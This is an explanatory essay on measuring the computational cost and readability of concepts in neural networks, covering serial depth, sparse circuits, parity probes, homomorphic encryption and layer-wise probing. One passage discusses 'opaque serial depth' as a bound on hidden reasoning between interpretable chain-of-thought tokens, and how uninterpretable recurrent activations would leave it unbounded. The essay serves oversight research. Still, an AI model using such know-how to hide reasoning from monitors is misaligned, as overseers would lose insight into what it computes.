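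For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order, but only three serial steps are needed when adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and then adding the last two sums.

Looking up an entry in the multiplication table takes more operations in a circuit than on a computer. A computer can jump straight to the entry, but a circuit made of two-way choices has to narrow 10,000 entries down to one, as in a knockout tournament. That takes 9,999 choices in 14 rounds, so the circuit is still shallow, but the number of operations grows with the number of entries.

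Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the serial steps in a small feedforward network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, one for multiplying the input by the weights and one for the ReLU.
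- The second has a depth of 4. Each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights in one step, adds the products in two, and applies the ReLU in another.
- The output has a depth of 3, because it has no ReLU.

The total depth is therefore 9. The network has 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 weights and performs 24 multiplications, 15 additions and 8 ReLUs, which makes 47 operations.

A plain feedforward network uses each weight exactly once per input, so the number of weights equals the number of multiplications. A wide network also does roughly one addition per multiplication. Unlike the repeated-addition machine, a plain feedforward network can't save weights by doing more work, because it needs two copies of a step's weights to carry out that step twice.

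### How networks separate the two costs

Unlike plain feedforward networks, language models apply the same weights to every token. On a passage of 1,000 tokens, a model multiplies by most of its weights 1,000 times. Most of this extra work happens in parallel. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula for Google's language model Gemma 3 27B, doubling the passage length adds only 20 serial steps to a total of more than 11,000.

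Loops add serial steps as well as operations. In a recurrent network, the activations for one token feed into the computation for the next, so a path through the network can grow by several steps with every token. The weights stay the same, so the description length barely changes.

Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, have a long description but need relatively little computation per token. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues examine a design with 64 experts per layer that uses 8 for each token. A full description of the model must include all 91 billion weights, but the model uses only 11 billion of them per token.

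Weights can also be redundant. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, merge pairs of features in the same layer that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. Merging removed parameters from image classifiers without retraining them or affecting their performance, and they found more redundancy in larger networks. The number of weights therefore overstates the description length. If two neurons are identical, a description can list the weights of one and add that the other is a copy. The network still does the arithmetic for both until someone merges them.

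The largest increase in serial steps comes from writing out reasoning as text. A language model runs through all its layers to produce one token, then reads that token as part of the input for the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that one pass through Gemma 3 27B takes at most 11,662 serial steps, so writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning could take nearly 12 million steps in sequence, all with the same weights. This resembles the repeated-addition machine, which makes up for a short program by running longer.

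### Marginal cost

The costs so far cover the whole computation from the input onwards. But a network computes many concepts at once, and they can share most of that computation. The marginal cost of a concept is the extra computation the network needs for it, given everything it computes anyway.

For description length, the corresponding measure is conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as an input. Hutter gives the inequality

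K(x, y) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y)

which holds up to a constant. In words, one way to describe two things together is to describe the first and then add whatever the second still needs. If the second is easy to derive from the first, the addition is small, however long the full description of the second would be.

Suppose a network multiplies two-digit numbers by the digit method and must also determine whether the product exceeds 2,000. Doing this from scratch would take the seven operations of the multiplication and one comparison. If the network computes the product anyway, the only additional operation is the comparison.

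The number of serial steps doesn't fall in the same way. The product is ready after three steps, so the comparison can't happen before the fourth, whether or not the network also uses the product for something else. A concept can require few extra weights and operations and still be available only late in the computation.

Marginal costs also depend on the order in which concepts are counted. Suppose the network also computes a second concept, whether the product is a multiple of 7, and uses the product only for these two concepts. Removing either concept alone saves only its own last operations, because the network still has to compute the product for the other. Removing both also saves the seven operations of the multiplication. The two marginal costs therefore add up to less than the cost of the pair, and assigning the multiplication to one concept rather than the other would be arbitrary.

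Readout complexity gives a rough upper limit on marginal description length. If a linear probe can decode a concept from a layer, the network could in principle use the probe's weights to compute the concept in its next step, so it would need to add at most roughly the size of the probe to that layer.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour

Researchers can estimate the computation and description length that a task requires in a trained network by removing parts of the network until it can no longer do the task. The smallest set of parts they find that still does the task gives an upper bound on both. In ordinary networks this set tends to be large and hard to understand, because nearly all the weights are nonzero and each concept may be spread over many neurons.

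In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models that can't spread a computation across so many weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

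For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed target loss. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights between them. They deleted a node by freezing its activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser chose which nodes to delete by balancing task loss against circuit size. The researchers then counted the remaining edges.

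The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects whether a token is a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. In layer 10, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. When the researchers removed only the nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks fell severely. This is good evidence that the model relies on these circuits and has no backup mechanism.

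However, the count depends heavily on how the network was trained, not only on the concept. For the same task and at the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well. Even for a particular network, the count is an upper bound, because the imperfect search left in some nodes that made almost no difference.

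A small circuit may also do less than you would expect from its label. Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a flat or a nested list. It tracks nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, and Gao and colleagues could make the full model fail by using long lists. A circuit that counted brackets might have been larger.

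An edge count is only a rough measure of both computation and description length. Each edge is one weight and requires one multiplication for each token it acts on, but a description also has to specify where the nonzero weights are. Gao and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly L₀ log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. If N grows tenfold and L₀ stays fixed, each nonzero weight takes about 3.3 more bits to locate, but the number of multiplications by nonzero weights doesn't change.

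The size of a circuit also does not equal the concept's marginal cost. The string-closing circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network. The others may serve different behaviours. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Adding up the sizes of the circuits for several concepts would then count the shared weights more than once.

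Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one layer by layer, but describe the results as preliminary.

### Bounding the number of serial steps

Serial depth is easier to bound than circuit size, and bounding it doesn't require a trained model. To study how much hidden reasoning a model could do, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between points that people can interpret, such as the tokens of a written chain of reasoning.

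For each stretch between such points, they take the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They exclude enormous circuits, because a lookup table of every possible input and output would make almost any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. They therefore break the network's operations into simple gates and measure the longest path through them.

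For the four Gemma 3 models, at the longest input each supports, the bounds are:

| Model | Upper bound on serial steps per token |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The number in each model's name is its approximate number of weights in billions. The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Much of the growth in size therefore added parallel computation.

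Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bounds automatically. Its bounds for these models are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit. The program gives 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts design and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower serial depth than dense ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using mixture-of-experts, because that design has 28 layers and models with fewer layers tend to have lower bounds anyway.

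The bound also depends on what people can interpret. If a model fed its final activations back into itself instead of writing tokens, and nobody could interpret those activations, its opaque serial depth would grow with every pass. If a model kept uninterpretable activations in memory from one query to the next, its opaque serial depth would have no fixed limit.

These figures depend only on a model's architecture, not on what it has learned. They set an upper limit on how many serial steps any concept could take in one pass, but they don't show how many a particular concept takes. For instance, the attention head that closes strings is in layer 10 of its model, but the mechanism Gao and colleagues describe has only two stages.

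## Cases in which a concept is costly to compute and easy to read, or the reverse

Two concepts can be equally easy to read from the same layer even though the network computed one in many steps and copied the other from its input. A probe can also fail completely on a concept that the network has almost finished computing. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Easy for a linear probe to read | Hard for a linear probe to read |
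|---|---|---|
| **Representation cheap to produce** | An input copied unchanged into a later layer | The product of 16 inputs, when the layer contains only the inputs themselves |
| **Representation costly to produce** | The product of 16 inputs, after the network has multiplied them together | The result of a calculation on encrypted data |

### The parity of sixteen inputs

Suppose a network receives 16 inputs, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their parity, meaning whether the number of −1s is even. The product of all 16 inputs is +1 when that number is even and −1 when it is odd.

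A linear probe can learn nothing about the parity from the raw inputs. The probe computes z, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and converts it into a probability. If y is the parity, written as +1 or −1, the loss on one example is log₂(1 + e^(−yz)) bits. This loss is convex in yz, so its average is at least its value at the average of yz.

The average of yz is zero. Multiplying the parity y by one of the inputs cancels that input and leaves the product of the other 15, which is +1 and −1 equally often, so each of these terms averages to zero. The constant times y does too. The expected loss is at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which the probe would get by predicting 50% every time. The linear V-information is therefore exactly zero, however many labels the researchers have.

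A network whose gates each multiply two numbers can multiply 16 inputs together using 15 gates in four levels. For ±1 inputs, each multiplication is an exclusive or (XOR), because the result shows whether the two inputs differ. Eight gates multiply the inputs in pairs, four more multiply those results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. No circuit of two-input gates could do it with fewer, because each gate can merge only two values into one.

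| Levels finished | Gates finished | Activations at this level | Possible patterns | Linear V-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 | 16 | 65,536 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 of 15 | 8 | 256 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 of 15 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 of 15 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

After three levels, the network has done 14 of the 15 multiplications, but a linear probe still recovers nothing about the parity. The same proof applies at each level, because the activations there are independent and balanced. Keeping the earlier activations, as language models do, would not help the probe. The layer would contain 30 numbers, but each would be a product of at most eight inputs, so multiplying the parity by any of them would still leave a balanced product of the remaining inputs.

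Other probes would detect the progress. A probe with up to three multiplication gates recovers the full bit from the second level, and a probe with one gate recovers it from the third. A probe that stores the answer for every pattern needs 65,536 entries for the raw inputs, but only 16 after two levels. Readout complexity therefore falls steadily through the network, although the linear score stays at zero until the last gate.

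Accuracy can make a concept look easier to read than V-information does. When two activations are left, a rule that answers "even" only when both are +1 is right in three of the four cases. A linear classifier can therefore score 75% on the XOR of two balanced concepts even if no direction represents the XOR.

Suppose the network also carries its third input unchanged to the last layer. A linear probe needs one weight to read either this input or the parity, and it scores 1 bit on each, although computing the parity took 15 gates and copying the input took none.

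### The cost depends on the permitted operations

Computing the parity with two-input gates takes at least fifteen gates in four levels, but a neural network's units can take many inputs. A threshold unit, for example, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold, and 0 otherwise. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows how to compute parity with one hidden layer of such units.

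Let s be the number of −1s among the 16 inputs. The first hidden unit switches on if s is at least 1, the second if s is at least 2, and so on up to 16. An output unit adds up the hidden units with alternating signs. If s is 5, the first five units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so s is odd. If s is 6, the sum is 0. The alternating sum is a linear probe, so the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit in one layer.

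Parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, as *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out. With 16 inputs, the sum has 17 possible values, and the correct answer alternates from each value to the next. A linear probe's output can only rise or fall steadily as the sum increases, but a layer of units with different thresholds can match the alternating answers. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that ReLU units can also do this, with as many hidden units as inputs.

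Threshold units can also implement the tree. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) builds each XOR from a small network with two hidden units and connects these networks. It contrasts this layout with one that uses a separate hidden unit for every possible input pattern.

| Layout for 16 inputs | Units | Connections | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of two-input multiplications | 15 | 30 | 4 |
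| The same tree, with three threshold units per XOR | 45 | 90 | 8 |
| One hidden threshold unit per input, plus an output | 17 | 272 | 2 |
| One hidden unit per input pattern, plus an output | 65,537 | about 1.1 million | 2 |

The 17-unit layout has few units and levels but many connections, which is largely unavoidable with only two levels. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) shows that in two-level networks of sigmoid units, which are smoothed threshold units, the number of connections must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of inputs. With three levels, it need only grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

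Counting levels also leaves out the serial steps inside each unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include these steps, and by their method a threshold unit with 16 inputs takes six steps and the two-level network takes 12.

Parity takes much more computation when the set of permitted operations is more restricted. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) cites a classical result that circuits of ordinary logic gates with a fixed number of levels must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs to compute parity. A claim that a concept "takes four steps" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the permitted operations, just as a V-information score is incomplete without V.

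### How the costs fit together

Fix a set of permitted operations, and let C(a→b) be the smallest number of them needed to compute b from a. Then

C(input→concept) ≤ C(input→representation) + C(representation→concept)

Computing a concept takes at most as much computation as producing the representation and then running the smallest probe that decodes the concept from it, because doing both is one way to compute the concept. The size of that probe is the concept's readout complexity. The same inequality holds for serial steps, and for description length apart from a few bits needed to join the two programs.

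After three levels of the multiplication tree, the inequality is 15 ≤ 14 + 1. For the copied input at the last level, it is 0 ≤ 15 + 0, because none of the network's 15 gates are used to compute that input.

If a small probe succeeds, little computation remains between the representation and the concept. The network may already have used 15 gates (as in the parity example), none (as in the copied-input example), or a thousand if it was inefficient. To infer from a successful probe that the network used many gates, one would need a separate proof that the concept takes many gates to compute from the input. Such a proof is known for parity with two-input gates, but not for a concept like honesty.

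If the representation is the raw input, producing it takes no computation, and the smallest probe that decodes the concept is also the smallest circuit that computes it. Readout complexity then equals the minimum computational cost, but only if it is measured by the size of the probe. If it is measured by the number of labels needed to learn the concept, it can be low even when the concept takes a lot of computation. In a 16-bit version of Whitney and colleagues' parity example, a suitable learner would usually need fewer than 20 labels, even if the parity took 15 gates to compute.

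### Computing on encrypted content

Information can be present but unreadable, as in an encrypted message, and making it unreadable sometimes takes very little computation. Xu and colleagues point out that modern cryptography assumes there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. For instance, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. If a layer contained only the product, the product would determine both primes, but no practical probe could read them.

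Homomorphic encryption lets a system compute with content that nobody can read without a key. For example, a toy version of RSA, a common encryption scheme, encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Someone who has only the encrypted numbers can multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The holder of the key, which is 7, raises 17 to the seventh power and again takes the remainder. The result is 8, the product of the original numbers.

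RSA allows only multiplication on encrypted numbers. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses schemes that allow any combination of additions and multiplications. Decrypting the result of each step gives what the same computation on unencrypted numbers would have produced at that step.

A system could therefore run the whole parity tree on encrypted inputs. Anyone with the key could decrypt each level and find the same activations as before. Without the key, practical probes, linear or not, would recover almost no information at any level, including the last. The computation would also take far more than 15 ordinary operations, because each encrypted gate requires many.

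Readout complexity can be measured by the size of the smallest successful probe or by the difficulty of training one, and encryption also makes these measures differ. A probe with the key built in could decrypt the answer and need not be very large, but training a probe to find the key from labelled examples would amount to breaking the encryption. The last term of the inequality depends on the smallest probe that exists, whether or not any training method could find it. A failed attempt to train a probe therefore doesn't prove that this term is large.

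Lampinen and colleagues present homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, in which somebody has designed the representation to be unreadable. They note that it is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such constraints may lead learned systems to use simpler formats. A language model also has to turn its activations into probabilities for the next token, so it would have to decrypt anything that affected its choice before producing them. The example is good evidence that a system *can* compute without readable representations, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary training produces such systems.

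### Readable concepts in a random layer

A concept can also become readable without the network having learned to compute it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Each input feature is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and only a few are on at once. They prove that if the layer is wide enough, a linear readout can almost certainly recover, with a small error, whether both features in any given pair are on. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many neurons.

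Four neurons are enough to show how this works for one pair. The columns below give each neuron's weights on the two features, and the entries are its outputs.

| Features on | (+1, +1) | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout can compute the AND of the two features by adding the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the other two, and halving the result. This gives 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The XOR is readable too, because the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have opposite signs sum to 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise.

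In a wide random layer, the neurons divide into the same four groups for every pair of features. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and the layer does the same arithmetic whichever pair a researcher asks about. Making any one of these concepts readable therefore takes no extra computation.

Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may detect concepts that the network never uses. They distinguish two meanings of "linearly represented". In the weak sense, a flat boundary separates the activations for "yes" from those for "no". In the stronger sense, the readout must also be close to 1 for every "yes" and close to 0 for every "no". Two features can meet the weak standard with such a narrow gap that another layer of neurons can't make their combination separable. A probe with perfect accuracy shows only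 that a concept is linearly represented in the weak sense, so the next layer of the network may be unable to make much use of what the probe found.

### XORs in language models

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested another researcher's suggestion that language models make XORs readable even when they have no obvious use for them. Marks expected to refute it. The test used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The two concepts were whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". Their XOR is true when exactly one of these holds, and it is hard to imagine a model needing to know that.

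Marks trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 5,120 activations per token at each layer. The probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the XOR. A variation with the words "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" gave the same result.

Some people who replied to the post reported weaker results. One tried a different model with the concepts "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes scored over 90% on each concept separately but at most 75% on their XOR, which a linear classifier can reach without a direction for the XOR. That person had low confidence in the result. Another person reported scores above 75% in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, only in the last layer, after 16,000 training steps. The effect may depend on the model and the concepts.

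Randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the result for LLaMA. Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which erased what it had learned but kept the general statistics of the weights. Probes could still read the name and the word "not", but did no better than 75% on the XOR. This is consistent with the theorem about random layers, which assumes a wide enough layer and features that are usually off. In another small experiment from the replies, random layers made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

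Marks favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the XOR, and that the probe combines them. A reply suggested that two concepts interfere with each other when they share parts of the network. The model would then represent "Alice" slightly differently depending on whether "not" was present, and a probe could detect the difference. In both explanations, the XOR is a by-product. Another reply argued that some XORs might be useful, since "not" reverses whether a statement is true. This seems plausible for "not", but less so for a word like "banana", which doesn't have that effect.

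Training a network on one task can make XORs readable as a side effect. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network with 1,000 neurons on 100 features, three of which were on at a time. It had to report, for each of the 4,950 pairs, whether both features were on. Each neuron learned to use roughly two different weights, such as 0.1 and −0.25, so the neurons again fell into four groups for each pair. XOR was never a training target, but a weighted sum of the four groups gives it, apart from noise from the other features.

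In Newgas's example, the XOR is harder to read than the features themselves. The absolute values of its readout weights add up to about 26.7, compared with 13.3 for a single feature. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore usually learn the single feature rather than the XOR, although Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this.

The difference in readout weights may help to explain a puzzle that Marks raised. A probe trained to recognise true statements using only examples that begin with "Alice:" also did well on statements that begin with "Bob:". In the training examples, truth and the XOR of truth with "Bob:" have the same value. If the two directions had been equally prominent, the probe would have relied on both and failed on the "Bob:" statements. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the first and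 "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

A model can't make every such combination readable. One of the replies proves that a linear readout of the XOR of every subset of n independent features requires at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. A layer of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations, so it could make all these XORs linearly readable for at most 24 features. The probes succeeded on XORs of two features, and a thousand features have only about half a million pairs, compared with more than 10^300 subsets.

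## Measuring computation by the layer at which a concept becomes readable

Linear probes at successive layers might show how much computation went into a representation, which a single probe can't. If a probe can read one concept from the first layer and another only from the last, the network seems to have needed more steps to compute the second. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* turns this idea into a score and applies it to an image classifier.

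### A complexity score for visual features

The researchers trained a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet training set. It classified 78.9% of the validation images correctly. They then used an optimisation method to find features in its penultimate layer, which has 2,048 channels. The features are 10,000 directions that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce the layer's activations. A feature's value, z, is the amount of its direction needed for a particular image.

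Next, they trained linear probes to predict z from the activations at n points along the network. Their predictive family is the one with bell curves of fixed width, so V-information equals the variance of z times R². The complexity score is one minus the average V-information:

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_l(x) → z)

Here x is the image, f_l(x) is the activations at layer l, and the sum runs over all n layers. Suppose there are four layers, and two features each have a variance of 1:

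| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A high K therefore means that the feature is complex. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states that a higher score implies a readily accessible feature. That is true of the average V-information, before it is subtracted from one to give K. In the paper's appendix, as in the formula, a score of 1 indicates a complex feature that isn't available, and a score of 0 indicates a simple one that is fully available.

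The score also depends on the variance of z. A feature with a variance of 0.5 would score 0.5 even if it were perfectly readable at every layer. The researchers expect variances of around 1 because the network rescales its activations.

All 10,000 features are directions in the same layer, but a linear probe can read some of them throughout the network and others only at the end. This illustrates the difference between readout complexity and computational cost in a real network. Some of the variation in K may instead arise because the features aren't equally easy to read even at the penultimate layer. There are about five times as many features as channels, so no set of linear probes could recover all of them exactly unless their values were largely redundant.

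### What simple and complex features look like

To see what the features responded to, the researchers grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity included signs of low image quality, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for humans. The most complex included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. Image models are known to have trouble tracing thin structures such as insect legs and whiskers.

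The network's architecture helps explain how a simple feature reaches the penultimate layer. Like a language model's layers, each block in a ResNet adds new results to the activations it received instead of replacing them. The researchers compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. For the simple features, the activations passed along unchanged already carried nearly all the information after the third block. The complex features built up gradually, drawing on both the old activations and the new computations. The researchers found the same pattern in a different ResNet50, with different features, when they used V-information instead of their original similarity measure.

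Complex features also changed more when the researchers added noise to the image. They were less redundant too, so hiding some of the layer's activations disrupted them more. But a feature's complexity was not clearly related to whether it was concentrated in one neuron or spread over many. A feature can therefore be easy to locate in the penultimate layer and still become readable only in a late layer.

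### Changes during training

The researchers also tested how early in training each feature became readable. After each of the 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, they tried to read the finished network's features from the penultimate layer. Features with a high K tended to become readable later in training. The correlation was nearly 0.5, so K accounts for about a quarter of the variation in when features became readable.

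They measured a feature's importance by its average contribution, positive or negative, to the network's score for a class. After one epoch, importance had no obvious relationship with complexity. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple. Complex features still mattered collectively, because progressively removing them made the network less accurate.

The average complexity of all features rose quickly at first and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell as training continued. The researchers compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. They suggest that the network finds shorter programs for the features it relies on most, much as Levin's search favours programs that are short and fast.

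The evidence doesn't fully support this comparison because the researchers extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the top 1% late in training may not be the same features as the top 1% earlier. The average complexity could fall because simple features became more important, even if no individual feature became simpler. The paper also notes that features appearing in many images tend to count as more important, which may contribute to the trend.

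Even if the same features did move to earlier layers, their programs may not have become shorter. A feature could become readable earlier because the network had memorised more cases, which would take more weights and fewer steps. The paper treats program length and running time as tightly linked because deeper and wider networks have both more weights and more operations. This is reasonable when comparing networks of different sizes, but K compares features within one network.

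### The assumption behind the score

To interpret K as a measure of computation, the researchers assume that each layer makes every feature as linearly readable as it could be at that depth. In symbols,

I_V(f_l(x) → z) = I_{V_l}(x → z)

where V_l contains the predictors that could be built from l layers of computation followed by a linear probe. The left side measures what a linear probe can read from this network's layer l. The right side measures the best that a computation of that depth could do.

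The paper assumes this because a classifier must eventually make its classes linearly separable, so each layer plausibly works towards that. But training rewards only the final output. An early layer can do useful work that no linear probe detects, as in the parity tree, where the linear score stays at zero until the last gate. The paper acknowledges that the best way to compute a feature may temporarily make it less linearly readable. In that case the probes underestimate the available information and K overestimates the feature's complexity.

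The researchers also say that the assumption clearly fails early in training, when the network represents some features in a more complicated way than necessary. In the sedimentation result, a falling K could therefore mean either that the network found a shorter computation or that it put the results of a similar computation into a more linear format.

A successful early probe is easier to interpret. If a probe reads a feature accurately from layer 5, computing the feature takes no more serial steps than the first five layers and the probe perform, and may take far fewer.

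Layer numbers also don't account for width or shared computation. Two features that become readable at the same layer can have the same K even if one depends on five channels in each earlier layer and the other on five hundred. If the network uses the same curve detectors for ears and whiskers, the layers that compute the curves count fully towards both scores. A network that already recognises ears might need little extra computation to recognise whiskers, but K would not show this.

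### Layer-wise probing of BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information. A layer might discard information that an earlier layer had made readable, so they gave each probe a weighted combination of all the layers up to a given layer. They measured how much the probe's score improved with each additional layer.

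From these improvements they calculated an "expected layer":

expected layer = Σ l × Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

where Δ_l is the improvement from adding layer l. If accuracy goes from 80% at layer 0 to 90%, 94% and 96% at the next three layers, the improvements are 10, 4 and 2 points, and the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 6) / 16 = 1.5. The formula leaves out everything the probe gets right at layer 0, which contains only vectors for individual words or word pieces. For parts of speech, that was 89% of the labels.

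Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, the roles of participants in an event, and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Older language-processing systems carried out these tasks in a similar order. Individual sentences sometimes departed from this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. Their label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

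The layer at which a concept becomes readable, and therefore the order of concepts, also depends partly on which examples the researchers choose. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, studied context length, the distance between the words a probe has to consider. For every range of lengths they compared, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than named entities, such as people and places. But the order reverses if the relations in the test set are nine or more words long and the entities only three to five. They could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths for each task.

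### Subtracting what the input already provides

A concept that is already readable from the input needs no further computation to make it readable, so it makes sense to subtract what a probe could learn from the input alone. The obvious way is to train one probe on the layer and another on the input and compare their scores, though this can mislead when the layer and the input contain different information.

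Suppose that predicting a word's part of speech without any information gives an average loss of 3 bits, and that knowing the word reduces this to 0.3 bits. Suppose also that a later layer records only the cases in which the word is ambiguous, and that the layer on its own reduces the loss to 2.5 bits. The simple comparison subtracts the word's reduction from the layer's, which gives 0.5 − 2.7 = −2.2 bits. This makes it look as though the layer contributed nothing, although it contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

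Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe sees the baseline B together with the layer's activations φ(X), and the other sees B together with a string of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

In the example above, if predicting from both the word and the layer reduces the loss to 0.05 bits, the conditional V-information is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 bits.

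In ELMo, with the initial word vectors as the baseline, the simple comparison showed the advantage over the word vectors for parts of speech falling from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing showed a smaller fall, from 0.22 to 0.20. Hewitt and colleagues found a larger difference between the two methods in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. The part-of-speech information that the network had added remained readable much deeper than the simple comparison suggested. The decline in that comparison came from the loss of information already available from the word vectors. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors didn't change the pattern.

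Conditional probing can separate a copied input from a computed concept. In the parity example, with the 16 inputs as the baseline, a copied input would score zero at the last layer and the parity would score 1 bit. But the XOR of two inputs would also score 1 bit, even though it takes one gate and the parity takes fifteen. The method therefore detects that the network has added something a linear probe couldn't get from the baseline, but it doesn't measure how much computation that took.

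The measurement also depends on the baseline. The word vectors in these experiments represent each word separately, so anything the network copied from a neighbouring word would count as added information.

### How language models use their depth

Recent studies of language models often replace the trained probe with the model's own output step. The "logit lens" applies this step to the activations at an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. It can miss information that the intermediate layer stores in a different format from the final layer. The "tuned lens" trains a linear map for each layer to correct for such differences.

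In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to find the first layer where the model's eventual prediction ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, that layer was around 5 on average for words like "the", and closer to 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Gupta and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models use more depth for harder predictions.

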